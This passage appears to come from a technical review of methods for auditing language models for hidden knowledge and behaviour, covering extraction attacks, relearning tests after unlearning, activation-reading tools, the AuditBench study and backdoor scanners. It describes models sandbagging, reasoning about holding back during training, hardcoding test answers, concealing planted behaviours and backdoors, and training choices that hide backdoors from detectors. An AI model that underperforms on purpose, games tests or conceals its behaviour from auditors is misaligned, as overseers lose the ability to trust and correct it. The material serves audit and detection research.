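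All of these models underperformed because researchers had trained or told them to. But when Jang and colleagues gave leading models of early 2026 enough information about their own training, some reasoned explicitly about holding back. The experiment did not test whether they could keep holding back through a whole training run, which is much harder than reasoning about it.

### What the privacy methods can contribute

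*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes, in its survey of sandbagging research, monitoring written reasoning, applying classifiers to activations, and eliciting skills through training. The case for or against using privacy methods to uncover withheld skills therefore rests mostly on inference, apart from the two sampling tests in the auditing game.

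A divergence attack makes the model abandon its task, so there is no performance to score, even if the model recites a manual on the subject. The trial game tested an indirect use of extraction, recovering a password or trigger, which works only if the developer trained the model to predict that text.

Prefilling can help when a model refuses a task, because an opening such as "Here is the program" may make the model attempt it. *J-Anchor* (2026) proposes a defence against this use of prefilling. A secret word may be the next token after a prefilled opening, but a working program can take hundreds more tokens, which the model has to get right itself. Prefilling probably does little to improve the work of a model like Cedar, which already attempts its tasks but makes the mistakes of a weaker model. Training against refusals failed, which supports this but does not directly test prefilling.

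Completion might bypass a lock that depends on the chat format. It would be less promising against Cedar, because its red team used both educational web pages and conversations to make it underperform on many kinds of text.

Membership inference can reveal leaked test questions, and it might also help an auditor notice a suspiciously low score. If a model had clearly memorised the questions together with their answers but still got most of them wrong, the low score would need explaining. The auditor could then compare the model's answers with those of a control model trained on the same material. Even a large difference would be evidence only about those questions, not about the skill in general.

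## Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or teach it?

In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning brought out skills that prompting had missed, but it also raised the scores of honest models. Fine-tuning changes the model under audit, so if an answer appears only afterwards, the model may have already known it or may have learned it during fine-tuning.

Privacy researchers faced this problem when they fine-tuned chat models to make them emit old training text. Nasr, Rando and colleagues, who had made ChatGPT diverge with a repeated-word prompt, also fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public interface to weaken its training as an assistant. Cooper (2026), a co-author of that study, reports in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the fine-tuned model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles. The researchers again counted only passages of at least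 50 tokens. Such passages are good evidence that the model had stored the text before fine-tuning, if the fine-tuning data did not contain them. A short fact, such as the name of a town, is much weaker evidence because the model might have guessed it.

### Training on one author and extracting another

In the largest experiment of this kind, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one in about half as many words. After training on some books, each model received summaries of excerpts from a book outside its fine-tuning data and wrote 100 versions of every excerpt. The researchers tested 81 books by 47 authors in this way. Their main score pools all the versions:

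coverage = (words of the book that lie in a matching run of at least 5 words) / (all words of the book)

The coverage figures exclude five-word sequences that also appeared in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and no matching passage was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.2% on other books by the author they had trained on. When trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels, they averaged 48.5% on books by other authors. The paper's headline figure of 85 to 90% is for the most heavily memorised books, and the longest matching passage exceeded 460 words.

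Several comparisons narrow down the possible explanations.

| Comparison | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Train on Murakami, test on 32 other authors | Average coverage of 48.5% | The model learned the test author's style from the fine-tuning data |
| Train and test on five random pairs of authors | Close to the Murakami results | Murakami's novels have a special effect |
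| Train on Virginia Woolf's novels, test on *The Handmaid's Tale* | Close to the Murakami results | The effect requires recent, copyrighted books |
| Train on synthetic stories, test on the same novel | Much lower coverage | Practice at expanding summaries explains the whole effect |
| Compare two unrelated books | Average coverage of 0.9% | Any two books share this many phrases |

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best when its data resembles text from pretraining, as Woolf's widely copied novels probably do.

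Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from both before and after chat training, so the researchers could observe the memorised text directly before chat training suppressed it, rather than infer its presence from the model's output after fine-tuning. The base model's coverage reached 92%, with passages of up to 2,680 words. Chat training reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

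### Which objections matter to an auditor

Cooper argues that the coverage score is not a valid measure of memorisation, partly because five-word matches are too short. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel, and 100 versions of every excerpt give a model many chances to produce such phrases. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20 to 51% even though no version of an excerpt shared more than 20 consecutive words with it.

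A version of the paper that breaks coverage down by run length largely supports this objection. In the tests on other authors, 76.6% of the covered words lay only in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% lay in runs of 50 or more. Some results differed widely from the average, however. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

The prompts may also have leaked some of the text. Cooper imagines a summary in which Frodo and Sam decide to go down to the marsh. A model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of the book without remembering any of it. Removing shared five-word sequences would not catch this. Liu and colleagues found that the summaries contained, on average, 57% of the proper nouns in the excerpts, but that a summary's overlap with its excerpt had almost no correlation with the longest match the model produced.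 This suggests that leakage does not explain the long matches, but it does not test the short ones, which make up most of the coverage.

Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which the models cannot have memorised. The paper contains no such test. It compares books with text that the models wrote from summaries of unrelated books, which gives an average coverage of 11.1%, but those prompts could not leak the wording of the book being scored. The experiment with synthetic stories is not such a test either, because it changes the fine-tuning data but keeps the same test book. After this training, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* roughly tripled, from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest matching passage stayed at 18 words, so coverage can rise this much without any sign of longer recitation.

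These objections apply equally to an audit, where a tester could mistake a new writing skill, or details from the prompt, for stored knowledge. Cooper's remaining objection is that generating GPT-4o's text alone would have cost about $11,500, and nobody would pay that for scattered fragments of books they could buy intact. This weakens the paper's claims about harm to the book market but is irrelevant to what the models had memorised.

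Cooper accepts that the passages of hundreds of words are genuine extractions and that fine-tuning can reveal earlier memorisation. How much of each book the models can reproduce remains in doubt.

### Can training on some facts restore others?

Most facts are too short for researchers to prove their origin in this way. For these facts, research on unlearning offers the relearning test, in which researchers fine-tune a model after unlearning and measure how much knowledge returns. In the simplest version, which *BLADE* (2026) uses, they train the model on the material it was supposed to forget. This shows how easily someone could restore the material, but it doesn't show whether the model still had the knowledge, because a model that had lost the answers could also learn them from the fine-tuning data.

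Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by training on some of the removed facts and testing on others. The two groups must be independent, meaning that nobody could work out a test fact from the training facts. The years of unrelated historical events are a good example. In each run, they fine-tuned the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others, using multiple-choice questions. Their measure is

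recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after this training) / (accuracy of the original model after the same training)

Both models receive the training, so both benefit from practice with the question format. With Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was at least 88% for facts learned in pretraining. This is probably because unlearning had given the model a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, and training on some of them weakened that tendency, making the rest accessible too.

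This reasoning fails if the training facts help a model guess the test facts. To check, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and gave the same training to a model that had never seen these facts. Its best accuracy on the test questions was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

When the researchers taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three unlearning methods left a recovery rate below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so relearning recovered almost nothing in those two cases. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove. Most model organisms acquire their secrets by fine-tuning, so tests on them may be a poor guide to how well relearning recovers knowledge from pretraining.

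In another experiment, the researchers made sure the birthdays stayed in the model by fine-tuning only the first half of its layers on them and then applying unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and training on other birthdays raised it to 83%. The test can therefore recover facts added by fine-tuning if they are still in the model.

### Why later relearning tests disagree

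Finding independent facts is harder than it seems. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a model released before TOFU, a popular benchmark about fictitious authors, and fine-tuned it on questions about some of these fictitious people. Its answers about the others clearly improved. The model could not have already known anything about them, so the questions must share patterns that help with guessing.

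The conclusion can also depend on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned several unlearned models and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy returned to about its original level when they scored the letter each model preferred, but often did not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Some of what looked like recovered knowledge may therefore have been a recovered ability to pick letters.

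The most convincing results come from very small amounts of training. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts activations on the unwanted subject. On a biology test of more than 1,200 questions, the model scored 64.4% before unlearning and 29.9% after. Fine-tuning on five examples from outside the removed material raised its score to 62.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught it the answers to hundreds of questions.

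How closely the fine-tuning data must relate to the removed facts seems to vary. *BLUR* (2025) reports that even loosely related text can bring back some unlearned knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of related examples restored the knowledge fully, but unrelated examples did not.

Some models recover very little. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. The unlearning method may have removed the facts, or it may have hidden them in a way that training on other topics does not reverse. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss facts hidden separately from one another, for example in different layers.

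A damaged model can also appear to have forgotten something, as with gradient ascent in the MUSE benchmark. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning test on versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points, while some others regained little because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour. An auditor should therefore check that a model can still answer ordinary questions before taking its failure to recover as evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

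### Models that never learned the subject

A model may still contain knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made a cleaner comparison by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on potentially dangerous biology. On the questions that were hardest to guess from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the test did not show the options, the filtered models performed at chance.

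The researchers then fine-tuned these models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. Models that had learned the subject and then undergone circuit breaking, which scrambles their activations on it, quickly regained their knowledge. The articles were the same for both groups and unrelated to the subject, so the difference must come from what the models already held. This is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can reveal knowledge without teaching it.

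Training on the subject itself is different. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text and describe them as resistant throughout. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same result as showing how much training is needed to restore the lost performance. Either way, this is far more than the few hundred steps that usually undo suppression added after pretraining.

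Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, although the larger models needed more computation. A model can therefore recover almost completely after fine-tuning on material it knew nothing about before.

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples with the relevant biology removed. Both models gained about 2 points on the biology test. An auditor who tested only the filtered model might have mistaken this gain for hidden knowledge. In another experiment, documents full of deliberately false biology often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at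 exploiting patterns in the questions.

A control can also change how an auditor interprets a slow recovery. *UNO* (2025) briefly trained image generators that had unlearned a category, and gave the same training to a control model that had never seen it. With faces, every unlearned model produced more of the forgotten category than the control did, which suggests that the unlearned models had kept some information. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less than the control. Unlearning can evidently make a model slower to learn a category than a model that never saw it, so slow relearning does not prove that the information is gone.

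### Rules for using fine-tuning as evidence

These experiments suggest four rules for an auditor:

1. Train on data that cannot contain the target or help anyone guess it. The honesty training of the censored Qwen models meets the first half of this rule, because its examples did not cover the censored topics. Skills are harder, as Deeb and Roger point out, because practice on one programming task can teach a model to do another.
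2. Keep the dose small. Feng and colleagues recommend setting a limit on how much information a test may add to a model. They apply this to prompts as well. They estimate that a 100-token prompt, chosen freely by an optimiser, can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers to 55% of a 1,300-question test with four options.
3. Give a control model exactly the same training. This includes trying the same settings on both models.
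4. Compare the models throughout training, since two models can end at the same score after learning at very different speeds. *DETER* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning a suppressed model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one, after finding a suitable learning rate.

For a test on new questions, the auditor can subtract one learning curve from the other:

E(t) = A_suspect(t) − A_control(t)

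A(t) is a model's accuracy after t training steps, and E(t) is the suspect model's advantage. Suppose a company trains a model on documents that assign 200 secret projects to four towns, and then trains it to deny knowing about them. The company gives the auditor the list, along with a control model that never saw the documents. The auditor trains both models on 100 of the projects and tests them on the other 100. These results are invented:

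| Training steps | Suspect model | Control model | Advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 25% | −13 |
| 10 | 58% | 27% | 31 |
| 50 | 71% | 30% | 41 |
| 500 | 74% | 33% | 41 |

The suspect model scores below chance at first because it refuses many questions. Ending the refusals would raise its score to about 25% even if it knew nothing, so its improvement from 12% to 58% overstates the evidence. Comparing it with the control model avoids this error. After ten steps, the suspect model is ahead by 31 points with a standard error of about 7, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The control model's slow rise to 33% suggests that the assignments follow a weak pattern, perhaps because one town has more projects than the others.

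If the auditor had trained both models on the 100 test projects instead, both might have reached 98% after 500 steps, and the auditor would have learned nothing from the final scores. If the suspect model had improved faster at first, that would still have been a clue, but it might only have meant that the company's documents had made the model familiar with the projects' names.

Outside auditors will rarely have such a good control model. They can still adapt Cooper's proposal by testing the suspect model on things it cannot know, such as projects the company assigned after training the model. If fine-tuning raises the model's score on the new projects as much as on the old ones, the improvement is not evidence of stored knowledge.

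## How do the privacy methods compare with reading a model's activations?

Most tools that read activations don't change the model, so unlike fine-tuning, they don't risk teaching it the answer. An auditor can also use them on a denial whose text reveals nothing. But each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and it is difficult to work out what they represent.

### Turning activations into tokens, features and scores

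A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Most white-box tools use this vector, *h*, at one token and one layer.

The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write it as

logit lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(h))

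Here norm rescales the activation, W is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The method assumes that middle layers store a concept in the same form as the last layer, an assumption that often fails in early layers. A newer version, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies h by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer.

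A sparse autoencoder breaks the activation into a few components from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, or feature, and almost all of the strengths f are zero. Training produces the features without names. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, a person or a model names each one afterwards by looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. The name an auditor sees is therefore an interpretation, which may be wrong.

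A linear probe reduces the activation h to one score, w · h + b. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b using labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. The activation classifiers in the studies of factual questions and censored topics were linear probes. Probes take little compute to run, but each detects only the property it was trained to detect, so an auditor has to suspect something specific before building one.

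Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The auditor runs the model on two contrasting texts, subtracts one activation from the other and adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes:

v = h(honest) − h(dishonest), then h → h + αv

The output is ordinary text, which the auditor can compare with an unsteered reply. If the strength α is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

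### Tools that describe activations in words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The researchers insert that model's activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and ask a question in plain English. In one example, the model under study was a Taboo model with the secret word "tree", and the oracle named both the game and the word.

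An oracle may simply reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) checks for this by taking activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text. If the oracle's answers differ in a meaningful way, it must be using more than the tokens.

Oracles also don't indicate how confident they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on secret-word models. When the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one gave the highest accuracy and the most useful confidence estimates. This method is close to the exposure test from privacy research and also depends on a complete list. If an oracle doesn't report a concept, that is not strong evidence that the model lacks it. *When Activation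 Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that the concept can still be present in the activations.

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by training two models together. One writes a description z of an activation h, and the other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the error

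‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that this approach is indirect because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

A description can contain false claims even when it helps with reconstruction. If the text is about a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually have the right theme but the wrong details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. These descriptions are therefore more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for establishing a name or date.

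Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. But the descriptions may not have been necessary. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave two older Claude models a summary of this behaviour and three others from the same study, without the causes. For each behaviour, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

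Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested something closer to withheld knowledge. They chose facts that help a model predict text but that assistants get little training in reporting: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essayist's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its activations on that text. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate with the descriptions. Its activations evidently held information that it did not use when answering from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so descriptions may add less for stronger models.

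After the first 100 training steps, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the steps behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that further training replaces some information useful to an auditor with information that improves reconstruction.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to 12 models fine-tuned to conceal a word. The tool had been trained only on the original models, but its descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions. The tool could not have copied the words from the prompts, which contained none of them. An auditor who didn't know the word would still have to pick it out from everything else in the descriptions.

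### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look at what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both versions on the same text and subtract their activations:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They average this difference over 10,000 ordinary web texts, at each of the first five tokens. They then translate the average into tokens, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model writes. One of their models had been trained on number sequences that made it express a preference for cats. For that model, the average translated into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts had nothing to do with cats.

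The earlier checkpoint serves the same purpose as a reference model in membership inference, but subtracting its activations removes what any similar model would represent about the text, rather than the text's general difficulty. Both methods work best when the reference differs from the model being tested only in not having been trained on the data in question.

An original checkpoint does not quite meet that condition, because it was not trained on the rest of the fine-tuning data either. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each of their backdoored models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections, based on comparisons with the original model, were false. In one case, the method ranked the trigger just as highly in the control, so it was detecting a phrase that fine-tuning had made the model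 sensitive to, whether or not the phrase activated a backdoor.

They also compared methods based on differences in weights, activations and output probabilities. The best method, which used weights, placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Methods based on activations or outputs did much worse when training had also kept the model close to the original on ordinary prompts. Other changes hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods instead, so an auditor worried about deliberate concealment would need more than one kind of comparison.

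Without an earlier checkpoint, the auditor may be able to build a substitute, such as the model that Haselhorst and colleagues trained to match the suspect model's activations. Like a reference model trained without the target text, the substitute has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. On prompts that set off their Harry Potter backdoor, the gap between the two models' activations averaged about 204 standard deviations above the gap on ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 on prompts that came close to setting it off. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to test these near misses than prompts that contain it, so 3.7 is the more realistic figure.

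Comparing activations may also be unnecessary. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that asking a language model to describe the differences between two models' outputs worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### AuditBench: the same agent with different tools

In the AuditBench study, Sheshadri and colleagues compared the methods by giving the same auditor different tools. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. In all 13 settings it could write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. It ran 16 times on each model in each setting, wrote about 25,000 tokens per run and finished with ten guesses at the behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged that any of the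 ten guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides basic chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Completion, user persona sampling or prefilling, with its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
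| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three methods related to privacy attacks were the best tools in the study, but only when a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the outputs together. Without the helper, the agent used these methods badly. It never tried completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and it often prefilled replies with words the target model would probably have written anyway.

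Some of the improvement may come from the helper rather than the methods. The study never tested ordinary chat with varied prompts written by the helper, so it can't separate the two effects. The comparison with white-box tools is also uneven because the agent could give the helper a hint about what to look for, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoder and activation oracle results came from 50 fixed, generic prompts.

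Results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. They taught each behaviour with either 40,000 made-up documents describing it or chat transcripts demonstrating it. They also trained the models not to confess, using replies with any confession removed. For half the models, they used a stronger method, KTO, which also penalised examples of confession.

The agent did best on models trained on documents without KTO, succeeding in 51.3% of runs on average across tools. On models trained on transcripts with KTO, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat basic chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Helper-assisted completion reached 86.6% on the document-trained models without KTO and 82.6% on those with it. Raw completion suits these models because they learned their behaviour from raw documents. It works much like extraction, producing text similar to what the model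 trained on.

White-box tools also helped mainly on the document-trained models without KTO, where their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for basic chat. They made little difference on the transcript-trained models without KTO. On models trained with KTO, they scored 3.5 points below basic chat after document training and 3.8 points below it after transcript training. The two best white-box tools were activation oracles and steering with a vector derived from prefilled confessions. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little on any kind of model.

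The choice of tool can make a large difference for individual behaviours. On the document-trained model without KTO, the agent found scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with basic chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, 15 with helper-assisted completion and 15 with prefilling.

Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped, but user persona sampling with a helper revealed it in 15 of 16 runs after document training and 14 after transcript training. The simulated users often said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated staff from different companies. The sampling worked after transcript training even though Sheshadri and colleagues had trained those models only on the assistant's words. The same restriction was probably why the blue team's samples contained no passwords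 in the sandbagging game.

### Useful evidence that the agent did not use

A tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the audit. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that this evidence fits a known behaviour is much easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence.

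Misleading evidence can also waste the agent's time. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. With Petri's summaries, the agent sent the model about a third as many test messages as with basic chat. It identified a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60.

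The scoring makes AuditBench a measure of useful leads, not proof. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, an agent with ten guesses would succeed in

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of runs, even though 95% of its guesses were wrong. Real guesses are not independent, but the calculation shows how generous the rule is. A developer who received such a list would still have to test every item on it. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would accuse a normal model.

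### Are planted behaviours too easy to read?

Minder and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning makes white-box tools look better than they are. They gave a GPT-5 agent the activation differences from 33 model organisms, and it identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts.

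The researchers attribute this to overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, even on an unrelated web page. Removing this signal made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data but made two of the three tested better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no readable trace, which supports the objection that implanted secrets may be easier to find than natural ones.

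Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. Even one unrelated example for every ten on the subject weakened the traces substantially, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) later found this remedy unreliable in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models within each group showed the quirk about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two and about the same in four.

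Other training choices mattered more. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly to have it, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another quirky model's outputs. Quirks that the researchers built into one stage of the original developer's post-training, a more realistic method, were also among the hardest to find. The strongest results usually required comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint, and many leading commercial models have no natural equivalent of that checkpoint.

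Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two of these small models that expressed false beliefs about baking equally often, though one chatted normally and the other repeated itself. Across 19 models from the collection, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A benchmark may therefore overstate a tool's ability if fine-tuning left obvious traces, or understate it if fine-tuning damaged the model.

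They also audited 163 models trained to have one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. All three white-box tools helped the auditing agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding a bias about age. With text alone, the agent did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning. The correlation was 0.79, but it does not establish why some models were easier to audit. Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because in all six of their comparisons it made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's.

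### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues tested white-box tools on odd behaviors in ordinary models. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong upper limit for the output of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the names had caused the mistake.

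The researchers collected many such cases and turned them into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the chance that the change would alter the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It made the estimate with the conversation alone, and again with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

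None of the tools improved Opus's predictions. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, the change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across the settings tested. The overall result was the same when models from two other companies replaced Opus. Having Claude Fable 5 refine the prompts and settings overnight did not help either.

The tools influenced Opus's predictions, but made them worse about as often as better. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the questions where the change affected the behaviour.

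Karvonen and colleagues think that planted secrets are easier to find because they stand out. A Taboo model's activations contain a word that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for a concept that does not belong. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, and the auditor had to work out which of its many visible features mattered.

This task differs from finding a withheld fact, which may also be missing from the prompt. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using these tools to explain behaviour than against using them to find secrets. It does not show that completion or prefilling would have done better, because the researchers allowed only tools that read the model without changing its input or activations.

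## How much does a positive or a negative result prove?

Most success rates in these studies measure how often a method finds something researchers planted. An auditor has to estimate from a result how likely the model is to have the knowledge, which also requires knowing how often the method gives the same result when there is nothing to find.

### Measuring evidence as a ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a result:

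LR = P(result | the model holds the knowledge) / P(result | the model does not)

A ratio of 10 means that the result is ten times as common among models that hold the knowledge. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against the knowledge. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines this ratio with the auditor's earlier estimate:

odds after the result = odds before the result × LR

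The odds for a probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and a probability of 1% gives odds of 1/99.

In the LiRA experiments by Hayes and colleagues, half of the texts in the pool were members, as were 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores. A score that high therefore has a likelihood ratio of 713/287, or about 2.5. It raises the probability of membership from 50% to 71%, but from 1% to only 2.4%.

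### What the backdoor scanner's results prove

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. If it wrongly flags a share f of clean models, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 is (1 − f)¹³. This chance falls to 5% at

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 21%. At that rate, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.21, or about 4.

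If 1% of the models in a public repository have a backdoor of this kind, a positive result raises the probability that a given model has one from 1% to about 4%. Out of 10,000 models, the scanner would flag 88 of the 100 with backdoors and about 2,040 of the 9,900 clean ones.

The true ratio may be much higher, but 13 clean models are too few to show it. It would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm to bring the upper bound on the false-alarm rate down to 1%. Even then, a positive result would raise the 1% prior probability to only about 47%. False alarms also seem possible, since one clean model, Llama 2 13B chat, came close to the scanner's threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

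The scanner missed 12% of the backdoors and would pass at least 79% of clean models, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.12/0.79, or about 0.15. It lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.15%, or 1 in 650. If the scanner never raised false alarms, the probability would be 0.12%, so the uncertainty about false alarms hardly matters.

The miss rate matters much more, and it was measured in a narrow test. All 41 models had the same trigger and target phrase, and many differed only in their random seed or fine-tuning method. Suppose half of the backdoors an auditor worries about have triggers defined by meaning, and the scanner finds none of those. Its overall miss rate would then be 56%. Even with no false alarms, a negative result would lower the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.6%.

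### How a positive result can mislead

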